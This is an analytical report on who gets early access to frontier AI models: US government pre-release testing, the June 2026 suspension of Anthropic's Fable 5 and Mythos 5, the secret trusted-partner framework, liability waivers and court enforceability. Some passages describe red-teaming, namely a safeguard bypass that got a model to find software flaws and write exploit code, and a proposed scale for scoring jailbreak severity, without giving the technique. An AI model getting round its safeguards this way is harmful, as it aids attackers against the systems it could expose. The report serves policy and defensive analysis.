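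On 14 January 2003, Justice Marilyn Shafer of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, held that the ban was unenforceable and permanently prohibited the company from using the wording. She also found the wording deceptive because, as Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* explains, it tended to make customers think that "rules and regulations" outside the contract forbade unauthorised reviews. The attorney general had a similar theory. Princeton CITP's *Court Throws Out No-Reviews Clause in EULA* summarises it as a claim that the company had included a clause it could not enforce in order to trick users into believing that reviews were illegal.

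Accounts differ on why the ban was unenforceable. Princeton CITP notes that the court did not elaborate. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) reports that the court accepted the attorney general's argument that the notice was separate from the software's licence agreement. If that was the reason, a company could avoid the problem by putting the ban in the licence. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) calls the decision novel and warns software sellers that such clauses could lead to legal challenges and considerable penalties.

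The Network Associates case is most useful against a ban on publishing reviews in the standard terms of a product that anyone can buy, particularly if the wording makes a private rule look like a law. It is much less useful to an evaluator who signs a negotiated agreement about an unreleased model. The evaluator knows that the restriction comes from the contract, so the finding of deception would not apply, and the developer has a stronger claim to secrecy before a product goes on sale. Network Associates' customers also had the software on their own disks and could keep testing it even if the company disliked their reviews, whereas a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can refuse that evaluator access to the next model.

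## How do governments obtain early access and decide who else gets it?

Independent evaluators negotiate with developers for access to unreleased models, and the US government began the same way. Since 2024 it has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. It went further in June 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered a scheme for reviewing the strongest models before launch, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, and OpenAI limited the launch of a third at the government's request. Officials now also help decide which organisations get such models first, under rules they have not published.

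### Testing agreements with developers

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

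NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how developers give CAISI their models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then measure what a model could do if an attacker stole it or bypassed its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information that a company's own testers lack. CAISI can also test models after launch. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

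NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one aim of the agreements, so a developer can apparently launch a model whatever CAISI finds. The announcement sets no time limits and does not mention liability, so outsiders could not tell from it who would bear the loss if an official leaked a model without its safeguards. It also does not commit CAISI to publishing results. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a few days after Trump's June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models.

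The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before launch by agreement with developers. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But the institute depends on American companies for access to their models, and American law can cut that access off. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including British officials, from using Fable 5.

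### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with the government's own computer security. Its third section gave officials 60 days to set up a way to identify dangerous models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them.

To identify the models, officials must develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether a model crosses the threshold after consulting several other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but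 was poor at hacking would not be covered. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the law firm Latham & Watkins advises that, because the tests are secret, developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask that question while the model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

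Under the order, the government gets access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to security firms on 17 September and launch it publicly on 1 October. The government could have the model from 18 August, 44 days before the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model before its public release.

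During the review, the government is the early user, and the order makes its access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't define these requirements or provide a remedy if officials break them. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer whose model leaked from a government laboratory would therefore need a separate agreement or another law to recover its losses. A private firm in OpenAI's cyber programme is in a much worse position than the government, since it can owe OpenAI the full cost of harm done with its access key.

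The order does not define trusted partners either. It gives only the purpose of choosing them, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section directs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

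The order's third section ends by stating that nothing in that section authorises officials to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a source of licensing power, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which the order's general provisions expressly preserve. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

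### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

After the government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive required the company to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

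The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip makers from supplying particular buyers in China. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented. If this was the legal basis, it's also unclear how a tool for finding software flaws fits a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

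Anthropic complied but objected. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic also tested whether other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all eight that the paper lists could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

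If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. But the results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and the government has not published evidence to compare them with. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This finding is better evidence because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the directive, though it also reached the public through Anthropic.

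Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described these partners as a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could more easily control who used it.

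On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it first offered only a preview to a few trusted partners, and it told officials who was taking part. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider launch within weeks.

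The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest of Glasswing's members, including those abroad. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

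| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet launched |
| 12 June | No users | No users | Not yet launched |
| 26 June | No users | Selected US organisations | Small group of trusted partners |
| 1 July | Public | Selected US organisations, with talks about others | Small group of trusted partners |
| 8 July | Public | Selected US organisations, with talks about others | Reported clearance for a broad launch |

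When the controls ended, Anthropic published commitments to the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly, supply computing power for government tests, and share its findings about attackers before it publishes them. Wingrove and Metz had found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so these commitments may have been a condition of the clearance or an offer to improve relations. Anthropic said they were partly existing practice.

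Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score close to zero on the first point. With an agreed scale, both sides could have debated that score before the shutdown. But companies are drafting the scale to judge faults in their own models, so officials have good reason to check the scores with their own tests.

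### How the trusted-partner framework has worked

Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose their own early users. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a transfer of power from technology companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. This statement doesn't quite contradict the sources' account, because choosing a model's first users is different from approving its launch.

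In early August, De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Glasswing alone had about 200 members before the June shutdown.

On 4 August, White House staff briefed a group of companies on the newly completed framework. According to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the group included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that Nvidia also took part and that companies without an invitation remained uninformed.

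Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). By their account, it covers closed models, which the public cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and "national security risks" sounds broader than the cyber capabilities named in Trump's order. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. If the limit applies to the developer's own engineers as well as to officials, a review could slow the company's other work.

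Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, because testers see nearly the same model and safeguards as the public will. But it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. But nobody can recall an open model, so the case for checking models before launch is stronger for open models than for the ones the framework covers. One practical reason for the exclusion is that foreign developers could ignore an American review, so a delay would mostly hold back American open models. That reason concerns competition with China and doesn't address the risk that an open model turns out to be dangerous.

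Organisations that want to become trusted partners have had little information about how to qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about it. Anthropic publishes the credentials that a security tester needs for its Red Team Access tier, but the government has published nothing comparable. In August, it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the UK did not respond.

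Several groups have tried to get the framework published. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information. A left-right political coalition called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unresolved points, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

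Keeping the exact tests secret is easy to defend. If officials published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks most worry the NSA. But neither risk explains why a hospital can't find out how to apply for access. Secrecy may also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

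Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that hasn't read the framework is less able to plan a launch around the review and may discover late that it needs another month. Anthropic acknowledges that it worked closely with officials for ten weeks while they developed the approach behind the order. Its expertise helped them, but the work also gave it knowledge that a new rival lacks.

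Some restricted access falls outside the government's list. Since October, security workers have been able to apply directly to Anthropic for Mythos, and Anthropic describes a joint review with the government only for its highest tier. Trusted partners benefit most in the weeks before a launch, but their advantage could last much longer if a model never becomes generally available.

### The security case and the licensing objection

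The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. In a briefing, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns more specifically that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with very little human help. Early access gives the government the same head start as other defenders and lets officials compare a model's abilities with threats that companies may not know about.

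Supporters say the order extends what developers were already doing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's policies, points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and argues that the order standardises such arrangements while giving officials earlier knowledge of new abilities. The argument for public involvement is reasonable, since a company that chooses early users alone may favour its best customers. But officials can also have favourites, and without published criteria it is hard to tell whether they have chosen the organisations that most need protection.

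Many critics accept that governments should review powerful models but object to how the Trump administration does it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argues that the voluntary scheme is really an involuntary licensing system, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, and that OpenAI must have noticed this before agreeing to delay its own model.

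Strictly, a licence is a permission without which an activity is illegal. No developer needs one under the June order, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. The critics use the word more loosely, to mean that a sensible company would not launch a strong model against the government's wishes. OpenAI's behaviour supports them, because it changed its launch plan after a request and waited about two weeks for the go-ahead. A company that has received only a request, not an order, also has little to challenge in court.

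Anthropic's case fits the argument less well. The company had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government for weeks and had not refused a review, and the 30-day framework did not yet exist. The June action therefore shows that officials can stop a model after launch, but it is weak evidence that they punish companies for skipping a review. It may instead have taught developers that cooperating with government testers does not protect a launch. No developer is publicly known to have refused to take part since August. If one refused and then launched a covered model without trouble, the scheme would look much more voluntary.

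The government's motives are harder to judge because of its relationship with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling it out. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting the models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries that officials who decide in secret could abuse their discretion undetected. Its hypothetical example is the government making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria, it would be difficult to prove either way.

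De Mooy suggests how to keep the tests secret and still limit officials' discretion. For decades, the US government has published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes similar public thresholds for AI models and a maximum review period, after which a developer could launch by default. To extend the review, officials would have to cite a specific legal power and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The default would press officials to finish on time, but it could also let a dangerous model out if they were slow, so the scheme would need an emergency power that they could use quickly.

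In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe launches through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases". Clear rules would make both companies' launches easier to plan, though heavy rules could burden smaller rivals.

### Proposals in Congress

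Only Congress can turn the voluntary review into a general legal duty. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme with mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored it. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Hawley responded to Trump's order by calling for his bill to become law, and Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI urged Congress to make federal review mandatory.

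The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 relies more on disclosure. De Mooy writes that it provides for transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. It identifies those systems by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers can calculate before training whether a model will reach the threshold, which they couldn't do if a secret test decided which models were covered. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it, and a small amount of additional training can give an existing model new abilities.

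By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the newsletter Transformer. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in when the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is licensing in the strict sense. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though the regulator could block a model it found dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could see a model long before the last 30 days. It would also let the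 government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A law could give the government power to block a model's launch and still leave its choice of the model's first users as informal as it is now. To settle who gets early access, Congress would also have to require published criteria for trusted partners and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the decision. The Center for American Progress recommends mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Those safeguards would help a developer in Anthropic's position, but a rural hospital denied early access would need its own right to challenge that decision.

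## Does accepting the terms secure access?

When a developer vets its users, applicants must accept the terms to be considered for access. Their acceptance does not oblige the developer to supply the model unless the developer has also made a promise, such as "If the applicant passes our identity check, we will supply the model for 12 months." A developer that breaks such a promise may owe damages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms for vetted access set conditions for applicants but do not promise access to anyone.

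Under the August version of OpenAI's Participant Addendum, a firm must submit its information and "receive approval from OpenAI" to join. The firm controls only the first of these requirements. In June, OpenAI warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that no contract or purchase guaranteed access to the GPT-5.5-Cyber model, and it has since extended the warning to the whole Daybreak programme.

Anthropic may suspend, change or end a programme, or one customer's access to it, even after the customer has accepted the programme's terms. It must give notice only if those terms require it.

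Accepting the terms comes much closer to securing access when a preview is open to any customer. A company with a paid Google Cloud account can select Gemini 3.1 Pro and start using it without anyone reviewing its request. Google can still withdraw the model without notice.

Even a promise of access might be worth little under the usual liability terms. If Anthropic promised a hospital a beta model for a year and withdrew it after a month, the liability cap for betas would limit the hospital's claim to $1,000. To be useful, the promise would need a higher cap or a fixed notice period.

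### How users lose access after accepting

New security rules can shut out people whom a developer has already approved. OpenAI gave individual Daybreak users until 1 October 2026 to turn on Advanced Account Security and register a hardware key. In the OpenAI forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had had access since mid-April reported that their work email address was not eligible for the new security setting. OpenAI support suggested using a personal address. The user opened a new account and completed the identity check, then got a message that OpenAI could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible.

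A technical fault can have the same effect. Around 19 August, several people reported losing access to Daybreak Blue. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that support had blamed a fault affecting a limited number of users and advised applying again. The second application failed, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, reported losing access one day after receiving OpenAI's welcome email. These are the users' own reports, and people whose access works have little reason to post, so the threads are poor evidence of how often this happens.

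Approval for one model may not cover the next. Organisations in OpenAI's Red tier still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. Access can also end when a developer retires a model. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, although the Red-tier organisations that use it can move to GPT-5.6 Cyber.

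OpenAI can also suspend a firm without a refund, but no firm is publicly known to have lost access under that clause. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI rarely uses the clause, since a security company would be unlikely to publicize losing access.

A government can end access even when the developer and the customer both want it to continue. The Commerce Department did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and nothing customers had signed could have prevented it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers.

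### Which organisations went without access

No acceptance rates have been published, so the evidence about refusals consists of individual cases. The clearest pattern among these cases is by country, and ENISA is the best-documented example.

Some reports counted ENISA among Glasswing's new members at the start of June, but it had only received an offer. A source told Agence Europe that the priority was still to agree on terms and conditions. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the open questions included how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

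Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA was cut off after the order, while two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer and may use the model only for defence. Accepting Anthropic's terms at once might have shortened the negotiations, but it would not have lifted the American restrictions.

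The UK's AI Security Institute already had a working relationship with Anthropic. In April it published tests of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic nevertheless released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep further models from the institute. Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision on Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether the cause was government pressure, commercial caution or something else.

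Allied governments have noticed that their access depends on Washington. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, describes mixed reactions to Washington's demonstration that it could cut off access instantly. Techzine reports that the European Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could ease some of a developer's concerns about leaks, but it cannot prevent another export order.

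On 16 April, Anthropic's Pip White said that UK financial institutions would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, reports that they still lacked it on 29 May and that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, blamed political and licensing problems. OpenAI had meanwhile offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major UK banks. An aggregator is a weak source, but the account fits the pattern by country. JPMorganChase, an American bank, had been a Glasswing partner since the launch, so being a bank was not itself an obstacle.

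Not every organisation without access objected. Techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in April that "everyone is trying to gain access" but thought it right to limit access for now.

The evidence on applicant size is weaker. According to Stan, officials largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the White House's secret review framework. Small developers may therefore know less about how to qualify, but that doesn't mean they were refused more often. The people complaining on OpenAI's forum appear to be individuals, but a large company with the same problem would probably call its contact at OpenAI instead. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, so an organisation missing from the list may never have asked to join.

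### Would a waiver make a developer more willing?

Giving up the right to sue cannot put one applicant ahead of another if every applicant accepts the same terms. OpenAI's published criteria for Daybreak do not include how much liability an applicant will take on. Waivers could still help applicants as a group if a developer that was less exposed to lawsuits ran a larger programme.

How much a waiver helps depends on who would suffer the harm. Suppose giving a security firm access to a model creates a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $100 million in losses, with $5 million borne by the firm and $95 million by outsiders, such as hospitals whose systems it tests. The expected harm, averaged over many years, is $1 million a year, of which outsiders bear $950,000.

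If the developer were liable for all the losses, its expected liability would be $1 million a year. A complete waiver by the firm would remove its $50,000 share, or 5%. The hospitals could still claim the rest, because the firm cannot waive their rights.

The table compares the waiver with other terms. Its last two rows assume an indemnity that covers every outsider's claim, which is much broader than OpenAI's addendum.

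| Terms between developer and firm | Expected liability to the firm | Expected liability to outsiders, after any indemnity | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $50,000 | $950,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Liability cap of $240,000 | $2,400 | $950,000 | $952,400 |
| Complete waiver | $0 | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Waiver and indemnity from a firm that can pay $10 million | $0 | $850,000 | $850,000 |
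| Waiver and indemnity with full insurance | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row matters most in practice because developers already cap their liability, which leaves customers very little to waive. Replacing the $240,000 cap with a complete waiver would save the developer only $2,400 a year, about 0.25% of its remaining exposure. With Anthropic's $1,000 beta cap, the saving would be $10.

The 5% figure is based on outsiders recovering as large a share of their losses as the firm would. They might recover less, because they may find it harder to prove that the developer, rather than the firm, caused the accident. If outsiders recovered only a tenth of their losses, the developer's expected liability to them would be $95,000, and the waiver would remove $50,000 of a $145,000 total, or about 34%. But the $240,000 cap would again account for nearly all of this reduction. Adding a waiver to the cap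 would remove only about 2.5% of the remaining liability.

An indemnity can be worth far more to the developer than a waiver because it shifts the cost of outsiders' claims to the firm. Its value depends on whether the firm can pay. In the example, if the firm had $10 million available, the developer would still have to pay $85 million of the $95 million award. An applicant with good insurance might therefore reassure a developer much more than one that signs a sweeping waiver but has little money.

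Developers also face risks other than lawsuits. Even with a waiver in place, a customer that misuses a cyber model can damage the developer's reputation or prompt a government to restrict the model for everyone.

The case for waivers is stronger when the user bears most of the risk. Suppose a manufacturer wants to try a model on a copy of its production-planning software, disconnected from live systems and customers. If 95% of the expected harm would fall on the manufacturer, its waiver could remove up to 95% of the developer's exposure, compared with having no limit on liability. This could matter to a start-up developer that one large claim would bankrupt, especially if it doubted that a court would enforce its liability cap. A person who volunteers to test a robot alone at home is in a similar position, as long as there are no visitors.

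### The Right to Try Act

The United States has tried a stronger version of this bargain with medicines. US Congress' *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) lets patients with life-threatening conditions use certain drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. Patients must have exhausted approved treatments, be unable to join a trial of the drug, and give written informed consent. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, and be in active development.

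A manufacturer that supplies a drug in compliance with the Act is not liable for the outcome. Doctors and pharmacists get similar protection, except for reckless or wilful misconduct, gross negligence and intentional wrongs. The Act also generally bars the FDA from using a patient's bad outcome to delay the drug's approval, which removes another reason for a company to refuse.

But the Act also protects manufacturers from liability for deciding not to supply a drug. It includes a statement of the Senate's view that it creates no new entitlement, so a patient who accepts every risk still has no right to the drug. FDA's *Right to Try* confirms that companies decide whether to supply their drugs and that the agency does not review individual requests.

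Patients can also use expanded access, an older FDA programme for obtaining unapproved treatments outside a trial. It requires the FDA's permission and does not carry the Act's protection from liability. The table combines the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* with totals calculated from its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* for drugs and biological products. The expanded access figures are for fiscal years, which start in October. In the first row, they cover fiscal years 2019 to 2022, while the Right to Try figure starts on 30 May 2018.

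| Period | Drugs and biological products supplied under Right to Try | Expanded access requests received | Expanded access requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 12 | 16,381 | 16,218 |
| 2023 | 4 | 2,398 | 2,362 |
| 2024 | 5 | Not available | Not available |

The columns count different things, and one drug can go to many patients. The first expanded access total also includes 6,292 emergency requests for biological products in fiscal 2020, during the pandemic. An earlier study's count of drugs allows a closer comparison. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the study identified 408 distinct drugs and fixed-dose combinations among the expanded access requests that the FDA allowed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Companies supplied 12 products under Right to Try in its first four and a half years.

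The FDA allowed about 99% of the expanded access requests in the table, so it was rarely the obstacle once a request reached it. But RAPS reports that, according to the FDA, companies turn down most expanded access requests, often citing supply or safety. Supporters of right-to-try laws instead blamed fears about liability and harm to a drug's development. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* lists liability as one of several possible reasons, along with limited supplies, staff and facilities, and concern about how regulators would use the results.

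If liability had been the main obstacle, companies should have moved quickly to Right to Try, which removed it, but they seem to have made little use of that route. This is evidence against the strongest claims for waivers, but it does not prove that liability is unimportant. Right to Try covers a narrower group of patients and drugs, hospitals already knew the older route, and its high approval rate gave doctors little reason to switch.

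Right to Try was a relatively favourable test of the waiver idea. A patient who takes an experimental drug usually bears most of the physical risk, so protection against that patient's claims removes much of the manufacturer's exposure. A cyber model can harm thousands of people who never used it, so a security firm's waiver should have less effect.

Reducing liability could, however, matter more to an AI developer than it did to drug companies, because supply is less of an obstacle. A company may have only a few hundred doses of an experimental drug, and protection from lawsuits does not produce more. An AI developer with enough computing power can serve another customer with the same model, and the customer usually pays.

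Drug companies that supply patients under the Act must send the FDA a yearly report on how many people they treated and any serious side effects. No similar federal requirement covers AI access programmes, so outsiders cannot count the applicants who accepted the terms but did not get access to a model.

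## Do US courts enforce waivers and liability caps?

A US court can refuse to enforce a liability cap, so a business that accepts Anthropic's $1,000 cap for previews may still be able to recover more. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on the liability terms attached to early access to a frontier model. The closest cases involve a few chatbots, a barbecue sauce, a research hospital and a summer camp.

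Private arbitration may partly explain the lack of rulings. Anthropic and OpenAI both send most disputes with business customers to a single arbitrator instead of a court, so an arbitrator could already have decided such a case without the public knowing. Arbitrators are supposed to apply the same law as judges, but a customer who thinks an arbitrator got the law wrong can rarely appeal.

California law usually governs these contracts. Anthropic's current business contract and OpenAI's May 2025 version both specify it, except for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, whose contracts fall under Irish law. A customer in California can challenge a liability term by arguing that it never agreed to the term, that the wording does not cover the harm, that the term is unconscionable (too unfair for a court to enforce), or that public policy forbids it.

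### Did the user agree to the terms?

On 13 August 2026, Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in San Jose, held that xAI's terms did not bind Austin Skaggs, who had used its Grok chatbot repeatedly. Skaggs accused xAI of passing private queries to third parties, and xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026), the sign-up page mentioned the terms in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, below four sign-up buttons and a line meant for existing users. On the chat page, xAI had not underlined the links to the terms. Freeman found that Skaggs had not had reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and so could not have agreed to them.

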